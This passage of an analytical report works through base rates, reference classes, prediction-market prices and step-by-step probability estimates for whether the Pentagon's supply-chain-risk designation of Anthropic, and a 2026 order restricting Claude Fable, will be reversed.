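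Removals that drew no notice have the opposite effect, because a count based on news coverage misses them and understates the whole-list rate. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed nine parties at their own request in a rule that also added eight others, and few people outside the trade would have seen it. Adding those nine to the 15 removals already counted for 2017–19 makes 24, about a third of the 69 that Lei and colleagues found. Even with all 69 included, the whole-list rate remains far below the rate for the famous cases.

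### How far the answer depends on the counting rules

| Change to the count | Cases | Reversed | Share | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 15 | 27% | 8.3% |
| Suspensions count as reversals | 55 | 18 | 33% | 10.4% |
| ZTE is dropped | 51 | 13 | 25% | 7.9% |
| Sandvine, Arrow China and Atempo are dropped | 52 | 12 | 23% | 6.7% |
| Laws and the Covered List are dropped | 32 | 14 | 44% | 21% |
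| Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic becomes final | 55 | 17 | 31% | 9.5% |
| The six blocks on AI products for the public are added | 61 | 20 | 33% | 11.0% |
| Huawei and ZTE count by Entity List entry | 126 | 16 | 13% | 2.2% |

Dropping ZTE hardly changes the total, but it removes two of the three settlements and the only Chinese vendor that has settled. The only remaining evidence for the settlement route would be Anthropic's 18-day case in June 2026.

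The annual removal rate depends most on whether one counts companies or list entries. Commerce listed Huawei with 68 affiliates and ZTE under four entries, two of which it later removed. Counting these as 73 entries instead of two companies cuts the rate to about a quarter of its company-level value, because each of the 69 Huawei entries adds more than seven years without a removal.

Researchers count listings in different ways. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, grouped subsidiaries under their parent companies by hand before analysing the listings of 1997–2020. Lei and colleagues recorded every addition, revision and removal as a separate event. Even the count of additions in a single year depends on the method. CNAS counts 143 for 2025, while the individual rules add up to at least 154 names.

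### Ordinary debarment

Most companies that the US government bars from contracts are debarred by agencies and are not on any of these lists. The usual reason is misconduct, such as a criminal conviction or a civil judgment connected with their work. Kaspersky told the D.C. Circuit that debarment would have been a milder alternative to its ban.

Debarment differs mainly in that it has an end date. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Period of debarment* (2026), its length should match the seriousness of the cause and generally should not exceed three years. It can last up to five years for violations of drug-free workplace rules, and on some other grounds it lasts one year unless officials extend it.

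A survival curve for debarred contractors would therefore stay fairly flat and then drop close to zero by the third year, apart from extensions and the few longer terms. In the pooled cases, 73% of blacklistings would still be in force at that point. Toshiba Machine's three-year ban is the only one of the 55 that expired at the end of its term. ZTE's 2018 denial order also had a fixed term, but it would have run for almost seven years if the company had not settled.

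Debarment is also easier to soften while it lasts. Agencies can continue a debarred contractor's existing contracts, and agency heads can waive the exclusion for compelling reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Debarment and Suspension of Government* (2011). An agency can also sign an administrative agreement with the contractor instead of debarring it, much like a settlement reached before a blacklisting begins. The Pentagon, by contrast, ordered its staff to remove Claude from every system within 180 days.

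Debarment rates are therefore a poor guide to how long a security blacklisting will last. Section 4713 sets no date for readmitting Anthropic and requires only a yearly review by the Pentagon, the same department that excluded it. If Anthropic were an ordinary debarred contractor, the Pentagon would be expected to readmit it by March 2029.

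## From base rate to forecast

Forecasters began making numerical predictions about Anthropic's exclusion within days of the designation, with only a handful of earlier cases to go on. Several of those predictions can now be checked against what happened. The errors came more from misjudging which court or official could lift which ban than from the base rates.

### A simulation of the two lawsuits

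In March 2026 Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, asked whether Anthropic would still be designated a supply-chain risk on 1 May. Its users put the probability at 50%. On 12 March a forecaster paid by the site to compete against them published an estimate of 43%, based on 200,000 runs of a simulation. The forecaster thought the answer would be no only if Anthropic was no longer designated under either section 3252 or section 4713.

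| Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The California judge grants Anthropic relief | 83% | Granted on 26 March |
| Her order also covers section 4713 | 45% | It did not |
| The D.C. Circuit grants relief | 70% | Refused on 8 April |
| A higher court suspends the California order | 22% | The government never asked for an emergency stay |
| The Pentagon withdraws the designation or settles by 1 May | About 8% | It did neither |

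The forecaster had singled out the path that events then took, in which Anthropic won in California but stayed excluded under section 4713. Multiplying the inputs shows roughly how likely the simulation made it:

0.83 × (1 − 0.45) × (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.14

The published figure was about 13%, the largest share of any route to a yes. Section 4713 was still in force on 1 May, so the answer under those terms was yes. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The simulation scored 0.32 (0.57²) and the Metaculus users 0.25. One question is weak evidence of which method is better, but the simulation's inputs can be checked separately.

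The 45% was the clearest mistake. Only the D.C. Circuit can review exclusions under section 4713, and Anthropic's complaint in California did not list that designation among the actions it challenged. At 5%, the path would have come out at 24%:

0.83 × 0.95 × 0.30 ≈ 0.24

The forecaster based the 70% on the wrong kind of case, lawsuits by companies over the Pentagon's Chinese military lists. The companies that asked for emergency relief in those cases got it, but from district judges who had examined thin evidence under the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic was asking an appeals court to suspend a wartime purchasing decision under a statute that no company had tested there. With 30% in place of 70%, the same path would have had a probability of 55%.

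An earlier version of the simulation put the designation's chance of surviving at only 14%, because the forecaster had assumed that either court could rule on both statutes. Correcting that legal assumption tripled the estimate, a larger shift than any change to the base rates would have produced.

The forecaster also put the chance that Anthropic would remain blocked in practice on 1 May at 91%, even if it won in court. That forecast is harder to score because the Pentagon was still removing Claude on that date, while civilian agencies were free to use it. The forecaster defined being blocked partly as government business "still tailing off", which fits the Pentagon but poorly describes the rest of the government. A forecast of practical return needs a test that someone can apply on the forecast date, such as whether a named agency has signed a new contract.

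### What traders paid, and for what

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so the price is roughly the probability that traders give it. Polymarket, one of the largest, offered contracts on whether Anthropic's designation would be removed by various dates. Under the rules, which Accrue's *Anthropic’s “supply chain risk” designation removed by...?* reproduces, the designation counts as removed if the government withdraws it or a court strikes it down. Court orders that only block it temporarily do not count, so the California injunction did not qualify. Government guidance that lets agencies work around the designation does not count either.

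At the start of May, traders gave Anthropic's "supply chain risk" designation a 6% chance of being removed by 8 May, after a fall of 27.5 points in a single day, according to the price tracker Orrery. In mid-May, traders in Polymarket's *Anthropic’s “supply chain risk” designation removed by...?* put the chance of removal by the end of the month at 16%. The designation was not removed by either date.

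Both prices were far above the base rate. Even the pooled first-year removal rate of 29% a year implies only about 0.5% for a period of six days:

0.29 × 6/365 ≈ 0.005

Traders had little reason to correct the prices. They had put about $1,700 into the 31 May contract and about $13,000 into all the dates combined. A trader who bet against removal at 16% would have tied up 84 cents to win 16 cents, and the market was too small for the possible winnings to justify the research.

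With a later deadline, traders could also have disagreed about who had won, even if they agreed on what had happened, because the rules were ambiguous. They describe a single designation, dated 5 March, but the Pentagon had made two. Judge Lin set one aside on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other a month later. The rules do not make clear whether striking down one is enough, or whether a ruling must survive appeal, since they mention both "a final court ruling" and rulings that invalidate the designation.

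### Forecasting the return of Claude Fable

FutureSearch did better on the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5. On 18 June, six days after the order, its median forecast was that Fable would return to American users on 12 July. It moved the date to 7 July after President Trump said Anthropic was no longer a threat, then to 9 July after several days passed without a deal. Fable returned on 1 July.

FutureSearch based its forecast on four possible explanations for the order. It estimated a return date under each one, then weighted the dates by how likely it thought each explanation was.

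| Reason for the order | Weight | Median return date |
|---|---|---|
| Political leverage over Anthropic | 52% | 9 July |
| Worry about foreign access | 30% | 9 July |
| Honest mistake | 10% | 3 July |
| Danger in the model itself | 8% | 18 September |

FutureSearch considered four explanations for why the government had acted. Those with a combined 92% of the weight led to dates within a week of each other, so FutureSearch did not need to know which explanation was correct. It only needed to be right that both sides wanted a deal, and it thought a deal was the most likely outcome under all four.

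FutureSearch gave a 29% chance of a return by 1 July, and the markets reached about the same figure after wide swings. Polymarket's price for that date peaked at 73% on 18 June, fell to 34% five days later, rose briefly to 51% and settled at about 30% on 25 June, the same as on the rival exchange Kalshi. The earliest price turned out to be the most accurate, though later traders had more information.

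FutureSearch's clear miss was on foreign customers. It gave them about a 5% chance of regaining Fable by 1 July and expected them to wait until spring 2027, but they got it back on the same day as Americans. FutureSearch had reasoned that the order was aimed at foreign nationals, so restoring their access would be the last concession. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick had imposed the restriction by letter, and once he had a deal, it was simpler to withdraw the whole requirement than to write a narrower one.

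A forecast based only on past settlements would have done worse. The two ZTE settlements took 89 and 386 days, which would have suggested September at the earliest. The daily talks, the president's change of tone and one official's power to end the order all pointed to a much quicker resolution. When a forecaster can see negotiations in progress, those signs deserve more weight than a base rate drawn from two cases.

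### Which past cases resemble an American AI company?

Anthropic's exclusion by the Pentagon could belong to at least three reference classes, the sets of past cases used to estimate a starting probability. That probability differs greatly depending on which class is used.

Foreign companies on the Pentagon's military lists make up the largest class. Like Anthropic, they faced the Pentagon, and those that sued over the 1260H list got off it at a rate of about 29% a year. However, their cases depended on whether the Pentagon had correctly described their ownership and ties. Nobody disputes who owns Anthropic, and the company openly acknowledges the restrictions that the Pentagon objected to. WuXi AppTec won by showing that officials had misread a web post, and Anthropic has no similar error to point to under section 4713.

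Supply-chain-risk designations should be the best match because they share the legal basis, but there are only four cases, even counting Homeland Security's orders against Kaspersky and DeepSeek, and two of the four are Anthropic's own. The only reversal so far, Judge Lin's ruling against Anthropic's section 3252 designation, is not yet final. The count also excludes any designations the Pentagon has kept secret.

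American firms that the president has punished by executive order are the closest match in another way. In early 2025 President Trump signed orders against several law firms associated with his political opponents. The orders directed agencies to strip the firms' lawyers of security clearances, keep them out of federal buildings and cut off government contracts. Some firms made deals with the administration. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued instead, and all four won in district court, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026).

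Perkins Coie's case moved quickly at first. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Trump signed the order on 6 March 2025, the firm sued on 11 March, and Judge Beryl Howell blocked much of the order the next day. On 2 May, 57 days after the order, she ruled it unconstitutional and permanently barred the government from enforcing it against the firm. She found that it violated, among other things, the firm's First Amendment rights and its clients' right to a lawyer.

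The appeal has taken much longer. The government filed it on 30 June 2025 and told the court on 2 March 2026 that it was dropping all four cases. It reversed that decision a day later, and the court let the appeal continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Judges Srinivasan, Pillard and Rao heard the combined appeal on 14 May, and no ruling is known. Lawyers familiar with the case thought the government would struggle to win and had its best chance on security clearances, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal*. The orders have been blocked for about 20 months without a final judgment, so by a strict count none has been formally removed.

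Under Laplace's rule, four wins out of four imply a 5/6, or 83%, chance of another win. The simulation happened to give the same probability of relief in California, where the reference class predicted well. Judge Lin, like Judge Howell, was reviewing a presidential directive against an American firm that said the government was punishing it for its views, and she ruled for the firm.

The law firms' record was a poor guide to how the D.C. Circuit would treat Anthropic. Morgan (2026), whose organisation filed a brief against the orders, described the firms as singled out for their past clients and pro bono work. The administration had no dispute with them over goods it was buying. The Pentagon had such a dispute with Anthropic, and a statute let it exclude suppliers. Two judges accepted that the contract dispute was the real reason for the exclusion.

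The right reference class therefore depends more on how the blacklisting might be reversed than on the vendor. The law firms are the best guide for a constitutional claim before a district judge, and the 1260H challengers are the best guide for a dispute over evidence. The ZTE and Fable cases are the closest matches for a settlement. None of these classes is likely to grow soon. FutureSearch gave a 12% chance that another leading AI developer would face an order like Fable's by the end of 2026, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027.

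### How often the full D.C. Circuit overrules its panels

Anthropic's petition for rehearing now matters more than any of those classes. Rehearing by all of a court's active judges, called en banc review, is normally rare. The D.C. Circuit held none between 2021 and January 2025, according to Law360's *En Banc DC Circ. Eyes Court Power Over FEC*.

The court has used it much more since President Trump returned to office, mostly after panels sided with his administration.

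| Dispute | Panel sides with the administration | Full court takes the case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing of two federal board members | March 2025 | April 2025 | Officials restored, 7–4 |
| Layoffs at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 15 August 2025 | 17 December 2025 | Sent back to the district judge, June 2026 |
| Freeze on $20 billion of clean-energy grants | September 2025 | By 2026 | Block on the freeze upheld, August 2026 |
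| Contempt inquiry over deportation flights | April 2026 | 22 June 2026 | Argued in September 2026; no ruling known |

Fox News reported the vote on the firings. Orrick's *D.C. Circuit grants en banc review, maintains district court injunction* (2025) describes the consumer bureau case, which the full court heard on 24 February 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Leaves EPA Grant Injunction Intact* covers the grants case. In the contempt case, the D.C. Circuit ordered a rehearing about two months after the panel's ruling (*In re*, 2026).

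Morse counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, and expects it to rehear Anthropic's case. The court's make-up supports that view. Democratic presidents appointed seven of its eleven active judges, and rehearing needs six votes. Judge Henderson, a Republican appointee, has dissented in Anthropic's favour. Judge Garcia, one of the seven, wrote the Hesai ruling on advance notice, which Anthropic says the panel failed to follow.

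The pattern looks stronger than it is because successful petitions make news and refusals seldom do. In *Shira Perlmutter v. Todd Blanche* (2025), the full D.C. Circuit refused the government's request to reconsider a panel's order protecting the head of the Copyright Office, though that refusal fits the pattern because it went against the administration. A better count would include every petition against a ruling for the administration, but nobody seems to have published one. Results were mixed in the disputes over the US Agency for Global Media. The Yale Journal on Regulation reported that the full court threw out an emergency panel's order in two cases and lifted its own temporary hold in three.

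None of the four disputes involved military purchasing, where judges defer most to the government. A win before the full court can also be short-lived. The Supreme Court let the administration remove the two board members again in May 2025, about six weeks after the D.C. Circuit restored them.

### Working through an open question

A forecast of reversal can be built in five steps:

1. Fix the event and the date. Say which instrument must end, which grade of reversal counts, and by when.
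2. List every ban that would have to fall for the answer to be yes.
3. For each ban, list the routes by which it could end, and give each route a rate from the cases that resemble it.
4. Combine the routes for each ban, then multiply across the bans if all of them must fall.
5. Adjust for evidence about this vendor, and for bans that would probably fall together.

A published FutureSearch forecast can serve as a check on the method. FutureSearch gave an 11% chance that Anthropic's designation would be formally vacated before 21 May 2027. Rescission by the Pentagon would count, but a temporary suspension would not.

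For the event to happen, the section 4713 designation has to end and Judge Lin's ruling against the section 3252 designation has to stand. The president's directive and Hegseth's ban on contractors do not affect this question, though a question about sales to civilian agencies would have to include the directive. Counting from 5 December 2026, there are 167 days left.

**The court route.** Three things have to happen for a court to end the section 4713 designation in time.

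- The full court has to take the case. The recent record suggests that it is more likely than not, while the general rarity of rehearing and the military subject pull the figure down. Take 60%.
- It has to rule by 21 May, less than eight months after the panel did. The full court took about eleven months in the grants case, and about ten to reach even a partial outcome in the consumer bureau case. Neither would have met the deadline, and Laplace's rule turns none out of two into 25%.
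- The ruling has to set the designation aside. Suppose that Anthropic has a 70% chance of winning on some ground. A win on notice alone might not end the designation, so suppose that 70% of wins would. Together that makes 49%, or about 50%.

0.60 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.075

The Supreme Court could not realistically rule by May.

**The Pentagon route.** Hegseth could withdraw the designation after a settlement or a review. In the pooled cases, those two routes together ended about 11% of blacklistings a year in the first year. After the first year, all the routes combined ended about 1.5% a year. Anthropic's first anniversary falls on 3 March 2027, so the higher rate applies for 88 days and the lower one for the remaining 79:

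0.11 × 88/365 + 0.015 × 79/365 ≈ 0.03

Parts of the government want Anthropic's newest models, but Hegseth refused to reconsider in June. FutureSearch also notes that government contracts bring in less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue, which gives the company little reason to drop its restrictions. Because this evidence is mixed, the 3% estimate can stay unchanged. A change of president accounts for four removals in the pooled cases, but the next one is not due until January 2029.

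**Combining them.** The chance that at least one of the routes succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.075) × (1 − 0.03) ≈ 0.10

Judge Lin's ruling must also survive. FutureSearch puts that at about 90%, citing an appeal that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has paused. But the Ninth Circuit paused it in April, according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026), four months before Lin's final ruling, so it concerned her earlier injunction. A fresh appeal would be unlikely to succeed by May, which makes 90% look cautious. Using it anyway:

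0.10 × 0.90 ≈ 0.09

The two bans would tend to end together, since a settlement would probably also end any appeal over section 3252. If Lin's ruling were certain to survive whenever the other designation ended, the forecast would be 10%. A forecast of 9% to 10% is close to FutureSearch's 11%, but this is only weak confirmation because both estimates depend on the same guess about how slowly the full court works.

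The next table shows how much each of those guesses matters.

| Change to the inputs | Chance that both conditions are met |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Rehearing is 30% likely | 6% |
| Rehearing is 90% likely | 13% |
| The full court is 50% likely to rule in time | 16% |
| The Pentagon is 10% likely to withdraw | 15% |
| The deadline is 31 December 2027 | 27% |

The last row assumes a 90% chance that the full court would rule by the end of 2027 if it took the case, and a 4% chance that the Pentagon would withdraw the designation by then. Moving the deadline by seven months triples the forecast, a larger effect than any plausible disagreement about the judges would have. Many disputes between forecasters may come from using different deadlines.

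### The same question with a different reference class

A forecaster without time to study the litigation might pick one class and apply its rate to the 167 days. The results for the section 4713 designation alone, before allowing for Judge Lin's ruling, are:

| Reference class | Record | Chance of removal by 21 May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 pooled blacklistings | 29% a year in the first year, 1.5% a year after it | 7% |
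| Companies that sued over the 1260H list | 2 removals in 6.9 vendor-years | 12% |
| Parent companies on the 1260H list generally | About 0.4% a year | 0.2% |
| Supply-chain-risk designations and Homeland Security orders | No final removals in 11.1 vendor-years | 0%, and at most about 12% |
| Law firms that sued over executive orders | 4 of 4 won their first ruling | No usable rate, as Anthropic lost its first ruling under section 4713 |
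| Built route by route, as above | See the steps above | 10% |

Most of these figures are at or below 12%, so with the deadline this close, the choice of reference class matters less than it first appears. It mattered a great deal in March 2026, before any court had ruled. The law firms' record pointed to an 83% chance of an early win, while the earlier supply-chain designations included no example of a vendor getting out of one. A forecaster would have done best to use both, with the law firms' rate for California and a much lower rate for Washington.

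The 0.2% rate is not a usable base rate for Anthropic, because it describes companies that mostly never challenge their listing, and Anthropic has been in court since the week it was designated. The 12% rate for companies that sued is closer, but it includes AMEC and WuXi AppTec, whose listings the Pentagon stopped defending, whereas the Pentagon has defended Anthropic's section 4713 designation at every stage and won.

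News will soon make most of these numbers out of date. If the full court agrees to rehear the case early in 2027, the 60% becomes 100% and the forecast rises from 9% to about 14%. The rise is small because the court would still have to rule by May. If the court refuses, only the Pentagon route remains and the forecast falls to about 3%.
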